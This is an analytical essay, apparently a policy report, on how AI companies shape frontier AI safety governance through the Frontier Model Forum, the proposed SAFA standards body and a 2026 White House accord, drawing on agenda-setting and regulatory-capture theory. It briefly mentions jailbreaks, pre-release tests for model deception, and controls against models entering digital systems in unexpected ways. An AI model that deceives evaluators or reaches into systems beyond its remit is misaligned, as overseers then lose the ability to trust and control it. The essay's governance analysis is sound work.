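# Industry-convened forums as agenda setters for frontier AI risk

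## How control of the agenda changes decisions

Agenda setting means deciding which questions a body takes up, how it words them and which options it considers. This happens before anyone votes, and outsiders rarely see it. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have started to do much of the agenda setting in their field. In 2023, leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for safety work. In September 2026, press reports described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a self-regulatory Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

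Governments have always asked industry for advice, but firms have a different kind of influence when they convene the body that decides which abilities of their technology are dangerous. A convenor founds the body, writes its charter and invites its members, so it can shape the result well before there is anything to vote on. Political scientists and economists have studied this kind of influence since the 1960s, mostly in towns, school districts and legislatures, and their work gives a fairly exact account of when it matters.

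### Issues that never come to a vote

American scholars of local politics used to measure power by who won contested decisions. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz thought this method missed a large part of the subject. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), which built on their 1962 article *Two Faces of Power*, they argued that a group also exercises power when it confines decision-making to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values and myths or its institutions and procedures. They called this nondecision-making. A nondecision is an issue that nobody decides because somebody has kept it off the agenda.

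Suppose the founders of a safety forum write a charter that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks. No one at the forum will propose a rule on AI systems that manipulate their users, so the members will never vote on one. A researcher who counted wins and losses in the minutes would find no dispute and conclude that no one had used any power, even though the founders kept the rule off the agenda when they chose the charter's topics.

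Non-decisions are hard to prove, however. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that the concept fails to separate issues that someone covertly keeps out from issues that drop out through a general bias in how people see a field, and that it gives little help to empirical research. The objection is fair, because if a forum never discusses manipulation, its founders may have steered away from the subject, or the whole field may lack a way to measure it. Comparison helps somewhat. When a government or university body with the same information takes up an issue and the industry body does not, deliberate exclusion becomes the more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

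Bachrach and Baratz also warned against overestimating the power of whoever makes the proposals. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, Congress will pass them all, but that record won't show that the president has power over Congress. They took this "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. Similarly, if every proposal from a forum becomes government policy, the forum may be leading the government, or its staff may be proposing only what officials would have accepted anyway.

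Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power from authority. One party has power over another when the second complies for fear of a sanction. The first has authority when the second complies because the request seems reasonable by the second party's own values and someone could explain the reasons if asked. An official who adopts a forum's danger threshold out of respect for its engineers is responding to authority. If the engineers could not defend the number, Bachrach and Baratz would call the authority "false". Neither kind of authority requires a threat, which is one reason this influence attracts so little notice.

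### The setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal worked out how much an agenda setter can gain, with local public spending in mind. In many American school districts, a board proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. The residents cannot amend the proposal, and no rival board offers another. If they vote no, a fallback applies, which is generally set by law and outside the board's control. The proposer, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the setter, wants the largest budget that will pass.

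The residents therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, not with the budget they would like best. The worse the fallback, the larger the budget they will accept. If the fallback is a closed school, a majority will approve a budget well above what it wants, and a setter who knows this will propose the largest budget that will pass.

Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that likes to spend and asks voters to replace an old bridge with a new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. When the department controls the agenda, the state of the old bridge does matter, because the more decrepit it is, the more expensive the replacement voters will accept. Romer and Rosenthal also proposed testing the model on Oregon school districts, which could levy a certain amount without a vote. That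 amount grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. Sixty years later, voters in districts that had spent little in 1916 therefore faced a very low fallback, in many cases zero. The model predicts that these districts should end up spending more than otherwise similar ones. It also implies, oddly, that a large majority of voters may be better off if the school board can impose some tax without asking them, since this removes the threat of having no school at all.

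The same reasoning applies to a safety forum and a regulator. In this example, a rule's strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a ban). The regulator's ideal is 70 and the forum's is 30, and each likes an outcome less the further it is from its ideal in either direction. The forum writes one proposal, which the regulator can accept or refuse. If the regulator refuses, the fallback applies.

If the fallback is 10, it lies 60 points from the regulator's ideal of 70, while the forum's favourite, 30, lies only 40 points away, so the regulator accepts 30. If the fallback is 50, only 20 points from the regulator's ideal, the regulator refuses anything below 50, and the forum can do no better than if it had made no proposal. In general, with a fallback of q, the regulator accepts any rule x for which |x − 70| ≤ |q − 70|, and the forum picks the x in that range nearest to 30.

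| Fallback | Rules the regulator would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 to 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 to 90 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 only | 70 |
| 90 | 50 to 90 | 50 |
| 100 | 40 to 100 | 40 |

The forum's power depends on how weak the fallback is. The rule is 20 points stricter in the fourth row than in the second, although neither side has changed its mind. The last two rows show that a fallback that is too strict also helps the forum, because the regulator does not want to live with it either. A law that would stop all AI development if talks failed gives a government less bargaining power than it might seem to, because a government that would hate to see the law take effect will settle for a much weaker rule. The regulator does best with a fallback it would be content to apply.

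The regulator does gain something in the second row, because the forum has brought about a rule of 30 instead of 10, and 30 is closer to what the regulator wants. It loses only in comparison with the 70 it would have written for itself. Much of the disagreement over industry forums probably arises because defenders compare a forum's standards to no standards, while critics compare them to the standards a capable government could have set.

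Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for AI. The first is that the setter does not control the fallback. Companies that convene a forum can also lobby the legislature that writes the fallback, so they may influence both the proposal and the alternative to it. The second is that only the setter can make proposals. If the regulator could amend the forum's text, it would change 30 to 70. If a second body could submit its own draft, the forum could lose to it. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's advantage to "barriers to entry" in the writing of alternatives, so a forum's advantage should shrink as those barriers come down.

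### When the setter can try again

The setter model covers one proposal and one vote, and assumes that everyone's preferences are known and that nobody trades favours. Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The restriction to a single vote matters most, because forums meet for years and return with new proposals.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, voters choose between her proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The voters look ahead, and the setter cannot bind herself to a plan. Under fairly general conditions, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, so even a good fallback does not protect the voters.

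Their example has four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter likes w best, then x, then y, and likes z least. The process starts at z. Three voters have the following rankings, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

All three voters prefer the starting policy, z, to w. With three rounds, the setter still gets w by proposing y, then x, then w, even though the majority votes sensibly each time. This is easiest to see by working backward from the last round. If x is the default in that round, voters 1 and 3 prefer w and pass it. If the voters instead rejected x in the second round, keeping y as the default, the setter would propose x again in the last round and voters 1 and 2 would pass it. The second-round vote is therefore a choice between ending at w and ending at x, and voters 1 and 3 pass x because they prefer w. In the first round, rejecting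 y leads eventually to x and passing it leads to w, so the same majority passes y.

The result depends on a property that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which means that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. A single scale like the one from 0 to 100 generally lacks this property. Problems with three or more independent dimensions almost always have it, as does any problem to which the setter can attach side payments. A setter therefore gains by bundling issues, even settled ones. She also gains from a deadline. Earlier research found that talks with no end date constrain her severely.

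The theorem applies to groups that decide by majority and disagree among themselves. A lone regulator with stable preferences and the right to refuse can't be harmed in this way, because it can reject every proposal and take the fallback. A forum comes close to the theorem's conditions when it packages thresholds, test methods and reporting duties together and brings the package to a divided committee that must vote by a set date. The lesson about fallbacks holds for one regulator deciding one question. For a committee deciding many questions, whether any member has a veto and whether anyone else can make proposals matter at least as much as the fallback.

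### Regulatory capture

The setter model takes the regulator's preferences as given. Theories of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, consider whether industry has shaped the regulator as well. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is designed and operated primarily for its benefit. Firms lack the state's power to coerce, and Stigler suggested they might seek to use it to obtain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or price-fixing. He expected them to prefer barriers to cash, since new entrants would soon arrive to share any subsidy. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

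Stigler's statistical evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran short hauls, which is where trucks competed with them most. But sparsely populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, so legislatures that cared only about road safety could have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese make this point in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, drawing on work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. They also note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, although almost everyone who writes about capture now cites it.

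Carpenter and the historian David Moss want stronger evidence before regulators are called captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argue that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily, often when it is plausible but unproven. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission met the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one interested lawyer predicted, but is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

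New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces their own definition, under which regulation must shift consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, and the industry must have brought this about by its own intent and action. A rule that happens to please industry does not qualify. In the same volume, Moss and a co-author re-examine an often-cited case, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters. Writers had long attributed the refusal to pressure from existing stations. Moss and the co-author found no evidence of improper pressure, and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

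Capture in this sense also comes in degrees. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the volume, Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's costs and the loss caused by capture from its benefits. If the benefits are 100 and the costs are 60, the rule is worth 40 without capture. A loss of 25 from capture leaves it worth 15, so the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. A loss of 50 reduces the value to minus 10, which is strong capture. Only then does it make sense to abolish the rule if nobody can repair it. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. The regulator in the setter example that accepts 30 when its fallback is 10 is in a position much like weak capture, since it is better off than with no proposal but worse off than it could have been.

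Two of the varieties of capture that Moss and Carpenter distinguish matter for forums. In corrosive capture, firms press for less regulation, whereas the firms Stigler described wanted more of it as a shield. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now the more common of the two. In cultural capture, regulators adopt the industry's worldview so fully that they believe doing what it wants serves the public. A forum where officials and company scientists develop a shared vocabulary for danger seems well suited to produce cultural capture, even if both sides act in good faith.

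The public interest is hard to define. In ProMarket, an online publication on the economics of regulation, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means a departure from what the law intended. This works fairly well for drugs, where the statutes are old and detailed. It doesn't work where lawmakers have yet to say what they want from a technology, and a forum that writes the first definitions may later influence the statutes people use to judge it.

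### Other reasons why industry might lead

Developers hold knowledge that nobody else has. Government institutes and independent evaluators have tested some models before release, but only with access that the developer granted, and the developer's own staff have often seen behaviour that outsiders have not. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of an analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, regulators in complex fields will depend on industry for information even when they sincerely pursue the public interest, and their decisions will tilt towards industry as a result. This may still be the best option for the public if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article sceptical of new technology statutes, likewise notes that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies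 comprehensively, and turn to experts in the regulated industry for guidance.

This account is probably right but incomplete, and it makes industry influence look less sinister. It also exposes a weakness in the setter example, which assumed that the regulator could see the proposal was a 30. A regulator who has to ask the forum how strict a proposed test is may accept a 30 believing it is a 50. Developers' knowledge is therefore a good reason to include them in these discussions, but it also gives them extra power. One can partly separate the two by looking at where developers have influence. If their influence rests on knowledge alone, it should be greatest on questions such as what a model can do and how to measure it. Developers have no special knowledge of how much risk the public ought to bear, so if their view prevails on that question too, their influence needs another explanation.

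A different account holds that large firms may want strict rules, because strict rules burden smaller rivals more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the view of Sam Peltzman, the economist who put Stigler's theory into mathematical form. Peltzman observes that large established companies can bear the expense of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. He sees the same effect in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. He does not conclude that such rules are bad on balance. Dickinson expects the large technology companies to shape AI rules in this way, and would therefore rather rely on general law such as tort and contract.

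In the setter example, this changes the forum's ideal from 30 to, say, 85, while the regulator's stays at 70. With a fallback of 10, the regulator accepts 85, so the rule is stricter than the regulator wanted. This is closer to Romer and Rosenthal's original case, in which the school board wanted more than the voters did. A strict standard from an industry forum therefore does not rule out industry control of the agenda.

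It is less clear how often large firms behave like this. In one of Stigler's own examples, the American oil import quotas of 1959 favored small refineries. The smallest received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The finding that corrosive capture now outweighs the entry-barrier kind also suggests that firms more often want weaker rules. AI companies may want either stricter or weaker rules, and members of the same forum quite possibly want different things.

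### Evidence from drug regulation

The AI bodies are too new to have much of a record. Drug regulation has one that goes back decades, and it is a useful comparison. In both fields, the products are technical and can do serious harm, and the companies that profit from them produce most of the evidence about them. In 2005, a British House of Commons committee found that the drug industry affected "every level of healthcare provision", from the first trials to the guidelines doctors follow. *Curbing the Influence of the Drug Industry* (Smith, 2005) reports that companies produced almost all of the clinical trials regulators relied on, and that the evidence reaching regulators and doctors was biased.

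Health technology assessment (HTA) is a public evaluation of whether a drug or treatment is worth paying for. It usually comes after a regulator has judged the drug safe and effective. The assessors compare its benefits and price with those of existing treatment, often using data from the manufacturer. Sometimes an assessment is terminated without a recommendation, usually because the company sends no evidence. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work. When NICE advised that drugs for Alzheimer's disease did not justify their cost, patient organisations urged the government to overrule it. Smith regarded those organisations as in many ways agents of the manufacturers.

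An advisory committee is a group of outside experts who advise a drug regulator and often vote on its questions. The regulator chooses the members, drafts the questions and may depart from the vote. Experts without ties to industry are hard to find. Smith wanted regulators to exclude key opinion leaders, the prominent doctors whom companies pay to speak and consult, but admitted that this would be difficult because they include many of the leading specialists.

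Since 1992, the United States has charged drug companies user fees, which fund the regulator that reviews their products. The fees pay for faster reviews, but they also make the regulator depend on the firms whose products it judges. The Commons committee raised a similar objection to the British health ministry's role as the drug industry's sponsor within government. It recommended moving the sponsorship to the trade ministry because it believed a health secretary could not serve both the public and the industry.

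A serious weakness of the comparison is that governments convene most of these drug bodies (the main exception is an international standards body that industry co-founded), so researchers have mostly measured companies' influence on bodies they did not convene. If companies can sway a committee that a government set up, it seems reasonable to expect them to have at least as much influence over one they set up themselves, but the drug studies don't show how much more.

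The fallbacks also differ between drugs and AI. A company that fails to win approval for a new drug generally cannot sell it, which is a fallback close to 100 on the 0 to 100 scale. A company with a new AI model can in most places release it unless a specific rule forbids this, which is a fallback nearer to 0. AI companies can therefore often do without a decision from the regulator. The Commons committee that held the 2005 inquiry had complete control of its own agenda, because Commons committees may investigate any subject of public importance. The government has to respond to their reports but does not have to accept them, and Smith expected it to ignore most of the 48 conclusions and recommendations. If ministers declined to act, the fallback was that nothing changed.

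A convenor can shape the result at several points between the founding of a body and a rule with legal force:

1. Convening the body, which includes writing its charter and inviting its members.
2. Choosing topics. For drugs this means the list of products that assessors will examine, and for AI the risk domains, or classes of harm, that a safety policy covers.
3. Drawing thresholds, above all the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model is treated as dangerous and extra safeguards apply.
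4. Choosing advisers and wording the questions they answer.
5. Paying for the work, and attaching conditions to the money.
6. Passing the body's wording into official standards and law.

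## Who convenes the frontier AI bodies and who sits on them

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all of American industry's major arrangements for frontier AI safety. They helped found the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and signed the White House accord of September 2026. Other large firms take part in only some of these. Microsoft co-founded the FMF and Amazon has a seat on its board, but neither signed the accord. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but have no seat on the FMF's board. Meta has a seat on the board and signed the accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body like SAFA.

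None of these arrangements can yet fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. They differ mainly in who wrote the rules, who else can join, and how much they leave each company to decide.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the FMF aims to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of frontier AI safety, and help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

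A company must meet three conditions to join the FMF. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which it can demonstrate through documentation, review processes and research. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the FMF's work. The first condition excludes universities, charities, independent testers and nearly all start-ups, however much they know about AI safety. The second leaves more room for judgement, because someone has to decide whether an applicant's evidence amounts to a track record. If the board decides, member firms are judging their competitors.

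The annual report lists six FMF board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No government, university or public-interest group has a seat. Four of the six work in policy or external affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs usually also lobby lawmakers for their company, so the same few people may be deciding what the FMF recommends and lobbying on the laws it could influence.

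Outside experts take part in the FMF's working groups but have no seat on the board that governs it. The FMF held regular working-group meetings with biosafety specialists from inside and outside its member firms, and these meetings informed three of its papers on biological risk. One of the papers sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, those that only trusted experts should see and those that companies should keep private. The FMF describes this paper as the preliminary thinking of its member firms.

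In March 2025 the FMF's member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The FMF's mandate was to build a channel between industry, civil society and government, but only member firms signed the agreement. Membership therefore has practical value beyond prestige, because a developer outside the agreement could be running a model with a weakness that its larger rivals already know about.

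The FMF publishes advice but has no legal power. A member that ignored the advice would risk its standing with the other members and perhaps its membership, while a non-member would risk nothing.

### The Hassabis proposal

In June 2026 the American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the government had vetted. After these episodes, developers could no longer assume they were free to release a model just because no rule forbade it, and the risk of an unpredictable ban made a predictable review more attractive.

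Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his proposal on 14 July. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival labs and European officials, who were best placed to block it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would probably provide most of the new body's funding too. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and any organisation with such a model would count as a Frontier Lab. The rules could apply to foreign developers and to open models, which anyone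 can download. Developers of weaker models would be exempt. The body would therefore decide which developers it governs, and could change that by updating the benchmarks.

His essay calls for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which a couple of seats would satisfy. In an Axios interview he went further, describing a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He did not say who would appoint the independent members, and their majority would mean much less if the labs did.

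Under the plan, labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", labs would have to pass them to sell in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed serious enough.

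Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests had been shown to work. This matters because companies that would rather stay in the voluntary phase could find fault with the tests for a long time. Hassabis expected the labs to help develop the early tests, and wanted the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety non-profit, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers. But Bengio called for a precise roadmap to a mandatory system, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

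The industry mostly liked the plan. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. More surprisingly, David Sacks also saw merit in it. Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's leading AI official, generally opposes technology regulation, but he preferred a self-regulatory body to direct government regulation of frontier AI. He was comparing the plan with its fallback, as voters do in the setter model.

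Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a White House version with the SEC as overseer. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, though a securities regulator seems an odd choice for AI. A president who wanted to act quickly could use the SEC without waiting for Congress to design a new system.

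Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of two rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from its first day to block a release. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, but they disagreed over whether the government should have the final say. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a regulator set standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research.

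### The plan for SAFA

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun to organise a body themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Not every large developer wanted it. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

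The three labs had originally wanted federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have reduced support among officials. But both articles rely on the same report by The Information, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, so they do not confirm each other.

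The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. This drops an important part of the July proposal, in which a federal agency would have overseen the standards body and could presumably have objected to its rules. Under the new plan, nobody outside the industry would have a formal right to reject SAFA's standards. The standards would also have no legal force, so the labs would control the text but would no longer have a way to impose it on others.

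According to 李, the working group envisioned that SAFA would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group had also not set out any enforcement powers for SAFA.

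It was also unclear which models SAFA would cover. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, as in Hassabis's plan, but nobody had set its membership rules. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Being exempt from the first round saves these firms some money, but their competitors could finish writing the standards before these firms have to deal with them.

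The reported candidates for SAFA's leadership come from both American parties. For posts such as chief executive and chair, the working group discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The sources told The Information that the group had not yet approached some of these people, and could not say whether all were still under consideration.

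A chief executive with an independent reputation would make it harder for the founders to dictate results, but could still have ties to them. Christiano, for example, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, which would connect him to one of SAFA's founders and to the government office whose work SAFA might duplicate. In a field this small, most people with the right knowledge probably have similar ties, so a rule on who can dismiss the chief executive would be a more useful protection.

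Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had not launched by early December.

### The accord of 29 September

Five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a different document at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but did not sign. According to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi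 Jinping and then drafted the text.

If those reports are right, a man who advised against one industry body wrote the text that the White House adopted in its place. Washington had more than one proposal to choose from for a few weeks in September, which should have weakened the agenda setter's advantage. But a second proposal helps a regulator who wants strict rules only if it is stricter than the first. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, a regulator at 70 that already has a proposal of 30 gains nothing from a rival proposal of 15. An administration whose preference is nearer 15 would prefer the rival.

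Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the signatories' four commitments as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company is to set up controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its own staff enough authority to act on what they find. An external auditor then assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee reads the internal and external reviewers' reports.

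All of this happens inside each company. The accord creates no membership body and no common standard for the controls, and the signatories choose their own auditors. A firm could keep all four promises with quite loose controls, as long as someone checked that they worked as the firm designed them. Unlike the accord, SAFA does not exist yet, but if it works as planned, its standards would be the same for several companies.

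Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he announced no way of enforcing it. He said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and that, after consulting industry, he would choose someone to oversee the agreement. By December the government had a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs.

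The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By then it will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. One purpose of the controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to make sure that models do not get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways".

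These dates are firmer than anything in the original accord, but the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline on the list by the end of January without any auditor having reported on any model.

### Wider membership

Two older organisations also have members that are not developers. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice for AI in general. The founders divided the board seats equally between the companies and outsiders, and the partnership later admitted universities, charities and news organisations. It publishes voluntary guidance for members, including on how to release large AI models safely. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying that it had not seen the partnership change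 member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Outside members can put a subject on the agenda, but they have little influence if the companies need not act on what the body decides.

MLCommons is an engineering consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and academics. It launched in 2020 out of MLPerf, a project that measures how fast hardware and software run AI models. In MLPerf, companies test their own systems under common rules, and rival entrants review the results before publication. The reviewers have a reason to be careful, because a chipmaker gains by catching a competitor's mistake. MLCommons has since produced a safety benchmark, which measures how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. It sets the method of measurement and leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies that don't take part lose only the chance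 to appear in the results.

| Body | Convenor | Membership | Outside seats | Powers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (2023) | Frontier developers that meet three criteria | None on the board; experts attend working groups | Publishes advice; members share warnings | No legal penalty |
| Hassabis proposal (July 2026) | Hassabis, asking the US government to act | Any developer whose model passes the body's benchmarks | Independent majority, plus government and open-source seats | Tests before release; could coordinate a slowdown | None at first; later, loss of the US market |
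| SAFA (not launched) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided; outsiders are candidates for top posts | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not set out |
| The accord (September 2026) | Trump; Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | No shared board; officials sit on a task force | Each firm writes its own controls and hires its auditor | "Morally binding" only |
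| Partnership on AI | Five technology companies (2016) | Companies, universities, charities, media | Half of the board at the start | Publishes guidance | None |
| MLCommons | Companies and academics (2020) | Chipmakers, cloud firms, developers, academics | Academics take part | Runs benchmarks and publishes results | Absence from the results |

### The case for industry bodies and the objections

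The best argument for industry bodies is that the United States has little else. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said events had made an earlier set of House proposals obsolete. CAISI, the obvious body to run government testing, has had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. If the government will not hire people trained at the labs, it will have difficulty finding anyone who can check the labs' work.

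Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Even some critics of industry control agree that expertise in testing frontier models has moved increasingly into private companies. They include Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, both former chief AI officials at American government agencies, and Kat Duffy. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the three want the companies to lend technical staff to build shared testing tools.

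Industry bodies can probably update a benchmark faster than a legislature can amend a law, but they too seem to take a long time to get competitors to accept a common obligation, which weakens the argument for them based on speed. Hassabis hoped to have his body running "before year-end", and SAFA has not launched. The FMF took until March 2025 to sign its information-sharing agreement. The accord went from signing to dated commitments in about two months, partly because it asked the companies to agree on so little.

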